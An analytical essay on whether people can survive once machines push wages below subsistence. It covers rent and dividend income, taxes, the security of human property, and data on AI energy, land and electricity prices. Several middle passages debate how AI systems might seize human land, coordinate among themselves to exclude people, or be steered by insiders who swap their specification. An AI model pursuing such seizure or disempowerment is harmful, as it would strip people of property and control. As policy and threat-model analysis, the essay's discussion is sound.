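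Energy is an obvious candidate for a resource so plentiful that people and machines need not compete for it. In his lecture, Korinek says that wages are likely to fall faster than energy prices, and that food takes a lot of energy to produce. People use only a tiny fraction of the energy Earth receives from the Sun, and the 2017 draft by Korinek and Stiglitz adds that machines could also collect energy from beyond Earth. But in Korinek's model, machines multiply until an additional machine could not cover its upkeep, so a larger fixed supply supports more machines before it runs short. Competition would be avoided permanently only if machines had no use for what people need, or if something other than scarcity kept machines from using it.

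### If machines still need people

The third exception protects people if machines depend on something that only human work can provide. It can't apply in the simple example, where machines can do everything that people do, and the definition of AGI used here almost rules it out. A human customer's preference for a human waiter wouldn't count, because the machines themselves must need the human work.

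*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a separate model of how such a dependence could work. In the model, AI systems that share software and hardware sometimes fail together, and people can restore them. Some of the AI's activity helps people and some harms them, and the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

If AI can't restore itself at all, the human population can't dwindle to zero. As people become fewer, they repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. The AI then does less harm to people, and the human population stops shrinking. In one simulation, the AI population grows, people decline, the AI population collapses from lack of repairs, people recover, and the AI population starts growing again.

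Once AI can repair itself well enough to outgrow people without their help, the outcome is no longer guaranteed to favor people, because human decline no longer stops AI from growing. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting position, people came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of runs, and the chance timing of failures made the difference. That percentage depends on the numbers Lo and Zhao chose, but the loss of the guarantee does not depend on those exact values.

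Being essential to the machines does not protect many people either. If machines depended on 10,000 human technicians, those technicians could ask for very high pay, and the machines would have good reason to keep them and their successors alive. Everyone else would have to live on land they owned or on what the technicians spent.

### Early gains and later decline

Korinek and Stiglitz expect humanity as a whole to gain a great deal at first from trade and higher productivity, although people without useful skills already begin to lose income. Most of the scarce resources AI uses, such as silicon, are of little interest to people, so AI puts only modest pressure on the prices people pay. Skills that AI needs become more valuable. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of programming, which AI has since learned to do. At this stage, machines mostly use different resources from people and still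 need some human work, so two of Korinek's exceptions roughly hold. Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, calls the present relationship symbiotic.

Machines improve much faster than humans. Human biology barely changes, so a person needs about as much food as ever, while the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. If a machine's work per unit of upkeep doubled as often, it would rise from 0.7 times a person's to 1.43 times in about two years, and to ten times in under six more. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2017 draft says that humans will lose this race in the long run unless someone takes counteracting steps. Their later published chapter says that humans "may" lose it.

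At first, people may see only a more productive economy. But as AI systems multiply, they compete harder for land and energy, and the prices of both rise beyond what ordinary people can pay. People have to cut back, and eventually their real incomes are so low that the human population shrinks.

The human population can decline without anyone starving because, as Korinek and Stiglitz point out, people now choose how many children to have. It would shrink if a growing number of people decided they couldn't afford to replace themselves while giving their children the space, education and prospects they want. Others might hold out for a while by taking drugs that reduce their need for food, or by moving into a simulated world that uses less energy.

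The subsistence requirement therefore depends partly on what parents expect. If they think each child needs a bedroom and a university education, the population can start to shrink while everyone still has enough to eat. The decline may also correct itself, because when a population that owns land has fewer children, each child inherits more of it, and with rents rising they may soon be able to afford larger families. The population would keep falling towards zero only if people no longer owned the land, which is why Korinek and Stiglitz suggest limiting people's ability to sell it to AI.

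## The argument that ownership, not wages, keeps people alive

A landowner can live without working if the rent is high enough. Machines that push wages down may also push rents up, so some economists expect people to live well long after their wages no longer cover food.

### Living on rent and dividends

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation may drive wages below subsistence, but they expect most people to end up much richer. Wages are a good guide to living standards today only because most people get most of their income from work. People also draw income from investments, property and the state, and the essay predicts that these sources will grow enormously. (All three authors work at Mechanize, a company that wants to bring full automation about as soon as possible.)

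Proponents of this argument compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. Most welfare benefits go only to citizens, who make up the other 6%. Their minimum pension is over $5,700 a month, and they can retire as early as 50. After full automation, there might be thousands of robots for each human, compared with about sixteen migrant workers for each working Qatari.

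Hanson holds a similar view, although in his model wages fall with the price of computers. The economist Bryan Caplan restated Hanson's view in *What the Future Holds* after a conversation with him. In Caplan's version, wages fall to subsistence for people and machines alike, but people consume far more than their wages because they own land, capital and many robots, while the robots have only their wages. His slogan is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", which refers to Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing populations to get richer.

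Ann and Tom are hypothetical neighbours who each need an acre of land for food and shelter, plus some other goods. Ann owns three acres and Tom owns none. Machines then take over all the work, manufactured goods become cheap, and machine owners bid up the rent of land thirtyfold. The table gives yearly figures and counts the acre Ann lives on as both income and cost.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
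| Rent of an acre | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Other necessities | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of living | $5,000 | $31,000 |
| Wage | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Rent from Ann's three acres | $3,000 | $90,000 |
| What Ann has left after living costs | $18,000 | $59,000 |
| What Tom has left after living costs | $15,000 | $31,000 short |

Ann could manage with much less land. If *r* is the rent of an acre and *q* is the cost of other necessities, someone who has no wage and uses one acre can live on their own property if the number of acres they own is at least

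1 + *q* ÷ *r*

Before the machines, a person had to own five acres to live on the rent. Afterwards they need just over one, but the amount can never fall below one. Someone with half an acre now collects $15,000 a year, thirty times as much as before, but needs $31,000 to live. Each further rise in rents widens that shortfall. Someone who owns shares instead of land needs dividends that keep up with rents.

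### People who own too little

Many people are more like Tom than Ann. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no stocks in 2022. Real estate, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little from automation, because little of its value comes from land. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owning a house still protects people from rising rents, but they have to buy food.

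Barnett and colleagues concede that people with almost no capital might live dreary lives and "perhaps even starve", but they consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35%. They estimate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. They doubt that the rich could prevent this, because campaign spending has only small effects on voters and the rich have never managed to abolish progressive income tax.

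That record comes from a century in which governments and employers needed workers. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes the worry that people will lose their leverage once robots do the work. They had gained it because industry made it worthwhile to teach them to read and brought them together in cities, where they could organise strikes. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI which replaces labour weakens society's incentives to care about people.

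Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, and taxpayers keep the system going by funding courts that punish anyone who cheats. This is evidence that people can live on transfers without doing useful work. But most pensioners once worked, they can vote, and the people who pay for them expect to grow old too. Barnett and colleagues compare future adults to the children who stopped working once machines had made their families richer, but those children had parents to feed them.

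The prospects are worse outside rich countries. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment and making better use of their workers. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop helping once machines can do the work. Natural resources may not make up for it, because they account for only about 5% of world income and foreigners own much of poor countries' share, including about half of South Africa's. Qatar is also a good comparison here, because its migrants don't get the pension.

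Governments would also have to collect the money, and investors can avoid a tax by investing new money in another country. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor with equal holdings in two countries reinvests all the income in the one with lower taxes. At an interest rate of 5%, that country has twice as much of the capital as the other after about ten years. At 100%, which they consider imaginable in a fully automated economy, this takes one year.

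Land can't be moved to escape a tax. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that when machines replace workers, the long-run gains go to whatever remains in fixed supply, and that governments can tax these gains without discouraging production. So a government could tax the rising rents that make Tom's food unaffordable and use the money to feed him. A tax of about a third on Ann's rent would cover his living costs and leave her $28,000 after she paid her own. Trammell and Patel object that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is too little to hold down inequality. But it might be enough to keep people alive. If output grew tenfold and resources still earned 5% of it, their income would equal half of today's total output.

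The form of the payment affects how easily someone could take it away. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) favours a basic income paid from taxes if owners of capital come to receive all national income. Trammell and Ho note that a basic income leaves people dependent on the state's continued willingness to pay. A state investment fund gives the state a shareholder's claim on companies even if they move abroad, and shares in people's own names give citizens that claim directly. But these claims are worth something only if the company, or somebody with power over it, honours them.

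### The right to walk away

The LessWrong essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* questions whether people would keep what they own. Landowners can refuse to trade, like the countries in Ricardo's example and unlike horses, but only while others respect their ownership.

A party strong enough to take the other's land, or to force it to work, doesn't need to pay for either. Being productive doesn't protect the weaker party. The essay argues that even if people could make more from $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could, the superintelligence could probably force them to do it. In a comment under the essay, its author adds the qualification that the stronger party has no need to trade if it can force the weaker one to hand over its output without reducing that output. Forced workers often produce less than willing ones, which gives the stronger party some reason to pay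 them. That reason is weak if the land is worth more than the work, because seizing land doesn't reduce the sunlight that falls on it.

If property is secure, therefore, only people who live by their wages have to worry about the floor. Ann earns nothing, but nobody is entitled to ask whether she is worth the acre she lives on. If her property isn't secure, anyone who can seize her land can treat her as the owner treats the horse, by comparing the value of her work with what the acre would yield without her.

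The rise in rents that made Ann rich also gave others more reason to take her land. A thief would once have gained $3,000 a year from it and would now gain $90,000. In the earlier condition for preferring trade to theft, the value of her resources has risen thirtyfold, while the gain from trading with her is small because nobody needs her work and tenants pay the full market rent. To keep her land, she has to rely on the cost of taking it or on the stronger party's goodwill.

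### What seizure would cost

AI systems that tried to take people's property could be harmed in the fight. Guive Assadi, who also works at Mechanize, made this point to Daniel Filan in a podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Insurgents have often done great damage to much stronger enemies. Filan added that as the AI systems' property becomes more valuable, people could do more damage by destroying it, unless the AI systems also guard it better. Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a switch that can shut down or even destroy a piece of valuable equipment, so that people could stop machines much as strikers now stop work. They offer this as an extreme case and warn of immense risks if a government did it badly.

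Assadi expects the greater harm to come from lost trust. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, worth about $1 trillion. They could change the Constitution to allow it and would win a war. His main answer is that every other owner would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. He cites War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks took over Russian industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops from 1918 to 1921. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though the First World War and a civil war had also devastated the country.

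Assadi therefore proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property, so that they too would lose if property became insecure. He thinks this would protect people even if they lived entirely on what they owned without doing useful work. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, by Patel, similarly argues that both human shareholdings and the taxes for a basic income depend on AI systems finding it in their interest to stay within existing law.

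An older version of the proposal relies on trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that present law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering the other even though both would be better off at peace. If AI systems could own property and make contracts, the two sides could make many small trades, and whoever attacked would lose future trades. Salib and Goldstein say this is no panacea. In a discussion of the article, a reader asked whether AI systems would end up owning everything, and they answered that much depends on whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. A comparative advantage might not be enough, because people can have one and still produce less than their land would yield without them.

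Assadi's version avoids this problem but has another. The Bolsheviks took property from people who ran factories and grew grain, so the collapse in output is weak evidence about the effects of robbing people who produce nothing. Filan raised this objection in the interview. Property rights are useful because they let productive parties work and invest, so AI systems could deny them to humans and lose very little.

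Assadi replied by imagining several AIs of differing capability. The weakest still has work but expects better systems to replace it one day. If the strong may rob anyone who is no longer useful, its own savings will eventually be at risk, so it has a reason to defend human property now. Assadi anticipated the objection that upgrades might keep AI systems from becoming obsolete, and asked why upgrades couldn't keep people useful too. Filan answered that engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, but brains didn't evolve to be.

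The weaker systems also need some way to resist. Assadi suggested they might strike or demand higher wages, which could make robbing humans more trouble than it was worth. Filan pointed out that the strongest AI systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker systems could threaten to wreck the computers first, since a computer is much easier to break than a piece of land. He is probably right, but that also means human landowners would find it harder to make the same threat.

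### One law or two

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compared people living among far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country. He wrote that retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property. He thought people could prosper for a long time if machines applied the same law to people as they did among themselves.

Critics doubt that AI systems would respect human property. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he will steal from his neighbours. AI systems might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or build a third AI that both sides trust, and people couldn't take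 part in such arrangements. The supplement also describes a hypothetical city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions, and argues that we can predict humans will soon run it without knowing how they will take over.

Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He expects many kinds of AI to enter the economy gradually and work in mixed organisations under human law, so that no clear line divides AI systems from people. Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better organised than he is.

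Amazon and the ice-cream seller answer to courts and police that neither controls. The comparison suits a period when people still run those institutions, but not a later one when AI systems do. The mice are a poor comparison because they can't read a deed, hire a lawyer or warn one another. Human law does protect some owners who can't do these things, such as a baby who inherits a house, but the adults who enforce the baby's claim were all once babies themselves.

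Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly overtakes everyone else, since it would have no partners to alarm. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at 5–10%. His argument also fails if AI systems can coordinate so well that they don't need property rules. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement treats whether a single dominant AI will emerge as hard to predict, so the two sides disagree considerably about how likely these exceptions are.

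If people keep control of AI, the danger comes from whoever controls it. In a comment on the essay *On Owning Galaxies*, the blogger Scott Alexander said today's property might survive if companies succeed in training AI to follow a written specification that includes obeying national law. An executive who wanted to change the specification for his own benefit would need help from many people likely to object. He added that the people running AI companies and governments are rich and like the present order. Other readers replied that a whole company might train its AI to serve the company, or that an executive with the right access might replace the specification at the last moment. Alexander's scenario seems plausible, but in it property survives mainly because powerful people benefit from the arrangement.

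Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that Trammell and Patel tacitly assume property rights will last. He expects AI systems that are allowed to own capital to invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it, even if nobody breaks the law. If human wealth didn't shrink fast enough, he would expect the AI systems to seize it. He adds that the heavy wealth taxes Trammell and Patel recommend are themselves a mild way of not respecting property.

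This last point puts Ann's safety in conflict with Tom's. Tom survives only if a government can take some of what owners have, but if it takes too much, Ann won't survive. A land tax equal to the full market rent would take the entire $90,000 a year her land brings in. If the government shared the revenue among people, both of them could live on it. If AI systems set the tax and kept the revenue, Ann would lose her land without anyone breaking the law.

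### Land that nobody may sell

Ann could also lose her land by selling it, so Korinek and Stiglitz think the law may have to limit people's sales of land to AI. People who keep the land they live on don't have to pay its rising price, so a ban on transfers would create what the authors call a human "reservation" in an economy dominated by AI.

They expect people to be tempted to sell their land, partly because AI may be more patient. Suppose Ann would give up a yearly income for ten times its amount, and an AI would pay 25 times. An acre that brings in $30,000 a year is then worth $300,000 to her and $750,000 to the AI, so both would be happy with a price of $500,000. AI systems may also earn more from land than human buyers could, and so outbid them. Once Ann has spent the money, neither she nor her children will have wages to buy land again.

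Trammell and Patel share this concern, and suggest that the law might have to limit how fast people can spend their assets. Trammell and Ho mention a similar rule that would stop people from borrowing against future basic income payments, like the rule for American Social Security. A ban on selling land would probably have to cover mortgages and very long leases too, or people could give up the use of their land while owning it on paper.

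Energy needs a different rule because people use it up. Korinek and Stiglitz propose giving people permanent rights to a supply of it, or an income that rises with the prices of scarce resources. In Ann and Tom's case, that income would have to rise from $5,000 a year to $31,000. But it would help them both, while a ban on selling land does nothing for someone who has none.

In a footnote, Korinek and Stiglitz add that this all assumes superintelligent AI doesn't use its power to cancel the rights. A ban on sales could even make seizure more attractive. If the AI can buy Ann's acre for $500,000, it gains $250,000 without a fight, so seizing the land is better only if it costs less than $500,000. If the law forbids the sale and the AI has nothing else to gain from her, seizure pays at any cost below $750,000.

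## Whether people and machines will compete for the same land and energy

Ann's acre is worth buying or seizing only if machines can earn more from it than it earns now. Korinek's second exception also depends on whether machines want the resources that people live on. Researchers have recently measured how much electricity AI uses to do a given amount of office work, so we can now make a rough comparison between what machines could earn from the land and what it earns now.

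### Feeding one person

A body that uses 100 watts needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food a day, or about 2,065 kilocalories. Grain is the cheapest source. A kilogram of wheat holds roughly 3,400 kilocalories, so someone living on wheat alone would eat about 0.6 kilograms a day, or 222 kilograms a year. A hectare that yields 3.5 tonnes, close to the world average, would feed almost 16 people. At $250 a tonne, each person's wheat would cost 15 cents a day.

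People can't stay healthy on wheat alone. A varied diet costs several dollars a day in most countries (the calculations below use $4) and takes more land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, three times what a wheat-only diet needs, and a great deal of pasture. Even growing the wheat for one person takes about 900 litres of water a day, at 1,500 litres per kilogram, though most of that falls as rain.

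Producing and cooking food also takes energy. Farms, food factories, lorries and kitchens are commonly estimated to account for 30% of the energy the world's consumers and businesses use. That is about 500 watts per person, five times the energy in the food itself.

### An hour of office work by machine

The best measurements of the energy machines use to do professional work come from *Joules-to-GDP*, by Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026). They gave AI models 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations and had another AI model compare each result with an expert's. They counted the expert's time as saved only when the model's work was at least as good, but they counted the energy of every attempt.

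GLM 5.2, the model that produced the most value, used 119 watt-hours per task and saved an average of 1.64 hours of expert time, or 73 watt-hours per hour saved. A person who works eight hours a day needs food energy for all 24, which comes to 300 watt-hours per working hour. For each hour of work, the model therefore uses about seven times as much energy as the imaginary 10-watt machine of the earlier debate, but only a quarter as much as the person.

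The result depends heavily on the comparison. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, needed only about 26 watt-hours per hour saved, though it completed less of the work. When the experts had used AI themselves, GLM 5.2 needed about 210 watt-hours for each hour it saved them. These figures exclude cooling, training and chip manufacturing. The AI judge agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons.

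People who use AI agents heavily can consume much more electricity. *TokWatt* (Bahi 2026), a database of published estimates, puts a software developer's use of coding agents at 2,150 watt-hours a day. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calculated from his own logs that he averaged 3,000 watt-hours a day, ranging from 1,200 to 5,900. Both figures are close to the 2,400 watt-hours of food a person needs each day. Neither figure is accompanied by a measure of how much work the agents did.

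Electricity is a very small part of the cost of machine work. The figures from Zeinali and colleagues imply that GLM 5.2 cost $1.92 per task, or $1.17 per expert hour saved. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up about one cent of the $1.92, and nearly all the rest pays for the use of chips and other hardware. Another model they tested, GPT-OSS 120B, used 68% less energy than GLM 5.2 but cost almost the same to run.

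Other studies also find that machine work is cheap. In *Buildrix* (2026), a test of AI agents on building-engineering tasks, an attempt cost $0.58 on average, while engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours on each task. The agents scored 78 on average against the engineers' 84, and about a fifth of their attempts failed. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which tested older models, a task cost $0.94 to $2.39, compared with $24.79 for a human worker.

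Suppose competition pulled pay for office work all the way down to $1.17 an hour. Eight hours would bring in $9.36, which covers a $4 diet and leaves something towards a room in a cheap place. If hardware costs then fell by a little over half, a day's pay would no longer cover the diet. If they fell a little more than a hundred-fold, it would no longer cover the wheat. In both cases food costs the same as before, and no machine owner has bid for a single field. As in Hanson's model, cheaper machines could push office workers below the floor well before land becomes scarce. (Plumbers and nurses would have longer, since these tests cover only work that someone can do at a computer.)

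### A hectare of wheat, panels or servers

A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place produces about 1,000 megawatt-hours a year. A machine that uses 73 watt-hours for each hour of office work could do 13.7 million hours of it with that electricity. Wheat from the same hectare would feed almost 16 people, who could work about 46,000 hours between them at eight hours a day, every day of the year. The panels support about 300 times as much work because they collect roughly 72 times as much energy as the grain stores, and the machine needs a quarter as much energy as a person for each hour of work.

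An owner who was short only of land and wanted only office work would therefore already have replaced the wheat with solar panels. But running the machines for 13.7 million hours would also cost about $16 million a year, almost all of it for hardware. While chips are this expensive, land is a minor part of the cost of machine work, and the panels can go in deserts and on roofs instead of on good wheat fields.

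A farmer has to compete with the rent that other users can pay after meeting their other costs. The table uses illustrative round figures for one year.

| Use of one hectare | Sales | Costs other than land | Left to pay for land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | $875 | $600 | $275 |
| Solar farm | $50,000 | $47,000 | $3,000 |
| Data centre | $30 million | $29.9 million | $100,000 |

The data centre's revenue is over 30,000 times the wheat farm's, but it can pay only about 360 times as much rent. It also needs far more land than the hectare it stands on, because powering its three megawatts of equipment would take 26 hectares of solar panels.

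These comparisons hold only for one more hectare, with everything else unchanged. Data centre operators pay well for sites with a strong grid connection, but they don't need many. If nearly every wheat farmer switched to solar panels, electricity would become almost worthless and bread very expensive, so the remaining wheat farms would soon earn more than the panels.

If solar companies offered $3,000 a hectare in rent for every field, farmers could match them only if wheat sold for about $1,030 a tonne. A year's wheat for one person would then cost $228 instead of $55. That would be a disaster for many of the world's poor, but it is only 63 cents a day. Rent would have to reach about $53,000 a hectare before a day's wheat cost a full day's pay of $9.36.

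Machine owners are far from needing all the world's farmland. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2030. Solar panels on 950,000 hectares, an area equal to less than a thousandth of the world's cropland, could produce that much.

### Electricity prices so far

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours reported in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Their average draw was about 55 gigawatts, compared with the 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres took a larger share of American electricity, 4.7% in 2024.

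Data centres seem to have raised the wholesale price of electricity, which is what utilities pay to buy it in bulk. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) simulate the grid with and without data centres, and estimate that prices were 6.9% higher across the United States by 2025 because of them, and 15% higher in northern Virginia, where many of the country's data centres are. About half of the extra money paid to generators went to power stations that could already produce electricity for less than the market price. Their owners' costs hadn't risen, so this half is rent in the sense used here.

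Two studies of actual prices link data centres to more expensive electricity. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from an American energy think tank, reports a University of Southern California study that compared regions before and after new data centres opened and found that wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the following year. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) describes Cornell University research that put the 2025 price increase at almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas. The Cornell research found no significant change in places with fewer data centres, such as New York.

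It is much less clear that households have paid more. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that data centres lowered residential rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. The three explain that household rates cover power lines and other fixed costs as well as electricity. If a utility has $100 million of fixed costs and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, those costs add 10 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour. If a data centre raises sales by a quarter and the utility can serve it with its existing lines, the fixed costs add only 8 cents.

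Data-centre companies may choose states where electricity is going to stay cheap anyway, which would make data centres look more helpful than they are. To get around this, Watten and colleagues use the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, which helps to predict where data centres went. They assume that it has no other effect on electricity prices once they allow for each state's income and population. The highway plans predict data-centre locations only moderately well, and the assumption is hard to check, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

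Other estimates are close to zero. In the study that NCEA describes, household prices are 0.62% higher where a utility has twice the data-centre capacity, a difference of less than $1 a month. This is a correlation, and it appears mainly among small utilities owned by towns or by their customers. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found no statistically significant effect on household bills at the level where utilities set their rates.

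These studies mostly describe a period when the grid had spare capacity, and that period may be ending. Storrow (2026) reports in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* that American retail electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025. In Virginia, household prices rose by more than 13% in a year, according to Fortune (2026). Neither figure isolates the effect of data centres. A review by the Center on Global Energy Policy also points to storm repairs, grid upgrades, fuel prices and regulation.

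The clearest sign of strain comes from PJM, which runs the grid across a region from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when needed. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) records that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, and that price caps kept it from going higher in the last three auctions. Utility Dive reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of these payments, or 46% of the total over four auctions, to data centres.

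In the first seven months of 2026, demand from data centres added $10.48 to the wholesale price of a megawatt-hour, according to Utility Dive (2026). Epoch AI puts an average American household's use at about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so a utility that passed on the whole amount would add about $9 to the monthly bill. Some of that money pays for demand that doesn't exist yet, because the auctions cover future years and the market monitor counts forecast data centres as well as existing ones.

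Who pays also depends on how regulators divide the bill. The Cornell researchers looked at spending on new power lines across four large grids in 2025. They attributed $8.25 billion of it to data centres and just under $3.5 billion to households, but data centres paid about $3 billion and households paid over $16 billion.

### Projections to 2030

The effect is larger in most forecasts. Smith and colleagues project that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030 (range 9.5% to 15.3%). Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, model 371 data centre projects that companies have announced in Texas. In one representative case, the projects add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household electricity costs, or about $14 a month for the average household above. New gas power stations near the data centres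 would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

HEC Paris, a business school, reports a projection that wholesale electricity prices could rise by 20% to 40% in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas if nobody builds new power stations. Data centres' effect on the overall cost of living looks small. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, expect them to add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to American inflation in 2030.

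A collapse in demand for AI could also raise bills. Watten told Fortune that if utilities build for data centres that never arrive, the remaining customers will have to cover the cost. In the example above, a utility that spent another $50 million on lines for a data centre that never opened would need to charge 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for fixed costs instead of 10. Bills would then rise because machines had used less energy than expected, so higher bills don't always mean that machines are outbidding people.

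### Farmland and water

There is much less evidence on land and water, and most of it concerns planned data centres and people's worries. Nearly 90% of existing American data centres are in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas, according to Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (2026). In a survey of about 1,000 American adults, rural residents worried most about electricity costs, followed by the loss of farmland and the overuse of water. Such a survey can't show whether farm rents have risen or water levels in wells have fallen.

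A data centre could easily leave a town that shares its aquifer short of water without affecting the price of food, because wheat trades on a world market and water mostly doesn't. Local water shortages may therefore come well before any general rise in the cost of staying alive.

### When cheap machines make land dear

Machines could also raise the price of land without using any themselves, by changing how people spend their money. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song Zichen's September 2026 paper, studies this effect. Its households spent the money they saved from cheap AI goods on housing.

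Song's model has three goods. One is a basic resource that people can consume directly or turn into the second good, which is automated. The third is in fixed supply, like land. People divide whatever they don't spend on the automated good between land and the basic resource, always in the same proportion. Total rent is therefore

rent = *k* × (*M* − spending on the automated good)

*M* is the total amount of the basic resource, and *k* depends on how much people want land compared with the basic resource. Neither changes as machines improve, so rent rises only if total spending on the automated good falls.

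Whether people spend less on the automated good as it gets cheaper depends on how quickly they tire of it. Suppose a 1% increase in the amount someone has lowers the value they place on one more unit by ρ%. If ρ is above 1, people spend less on the good and put part of the savings into land. If ρ is below 1, they spend more on it and have less left for land.

Song ran simulations in which machines become 100,000 times as productive. The changes in the last column are his results, and the starting and final rents follow from his equations.

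| ρ | Rent at the start | Rent at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.77 | 0.05 | −3.716 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 2.78 | 9.91 | +7.131 |

He chose the inputs to check the theorem, not to fit data, so the table doesn't predict rents. It does show that the same machines could make land nearly free or more than three times as expensive, depending on what people want to buy.

The model leaves out the kind of competition that Yudkowsky and Korinek worry about. Making the automated good takes no land, so only people bid for land. Each person in the simulation has 10 units of the basic resource, and rent can never rise above 10 however good the machines become. If AI needs land and power, more spending on AI can raise rents directly, which is the opposite of Song's rule. Something like this may be happening in PJM's region, where the price of power-station capacity has risen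 along with the main AI providers' revenue, which the IEA reports grew fivefold in a year. To settle the matter, a model would need to include both effects, since people may spend less on AI while machines take up more land.

### Cheaper food or dearer land

Optimists can argue that AI will make food and energy so cheap that living costs fall faster than wages. Robots could farm, drive and cook for very little, and AI could design better crops and power stations. Watten and colleagues' argument about fixed costs also supports this view, because new demand lowers the average price of electricity as long as companies can freely build more capacity at a low enough cost. According to the IEA, energy use per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

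Total energy use has still kept rising, because people keep finding larger tasks for AI. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. The IEA expects that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% by 2035, while known uses of AI could save about 3%. These effects roughly cancel out, so they don't give much support to either side's view of the next ten years.

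Barnett's argument about land in his Epoch AI forecast applies mainly to a much later period, when technology nears its physical limits. Smith fears in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that AI owners will bid up the price of energy, and this concern doesn't depend on those limits.

Machine owners could afford to outbid people for energy. A tenfold rise in the price of electricity would add only about 6% to the cost of a task done by GLM 5.2, because electricity is such a small part of the model's costs. A household facing the same rise would have to turn off the heating. A shortage of chips now limits how much electricity AI companies can use, so cheaper chips would remove one of the things that protect households from being outbid.

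Farming can also get cheaper while land gets more expensive. The table gives the yearly cost of one person's wheat, using the wheat field from earlier.

| | Land rents for $275 a hectare | Land rents for $3,000 a hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Other farming costs are $600 a hectare | $55 | $228 |
| Other farming costs fall to $60 | $21 | $194 |

If robots cut farming costs by 90% and land stays cheap, wheat costs less than half as much as before. But if solar farms also bid land rents up to $3,000, wheat costs over three times as much as before, however good the robots are. So the optimists are right only if farming improves and land stays cheap, or if food can be produced with almost no land.

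One way to test which side is right is to track how many hours of machine work cost as much as a day's food. With a $4 diet and machine work at $1.17 an hour, the number is now about three and a half. If it passes eight, someone who works an eight-hour day at the machine's price can no longer afford a day's food. The optimists expect the number to fall, but it will rise if machine work gets cheaper faster than food does.

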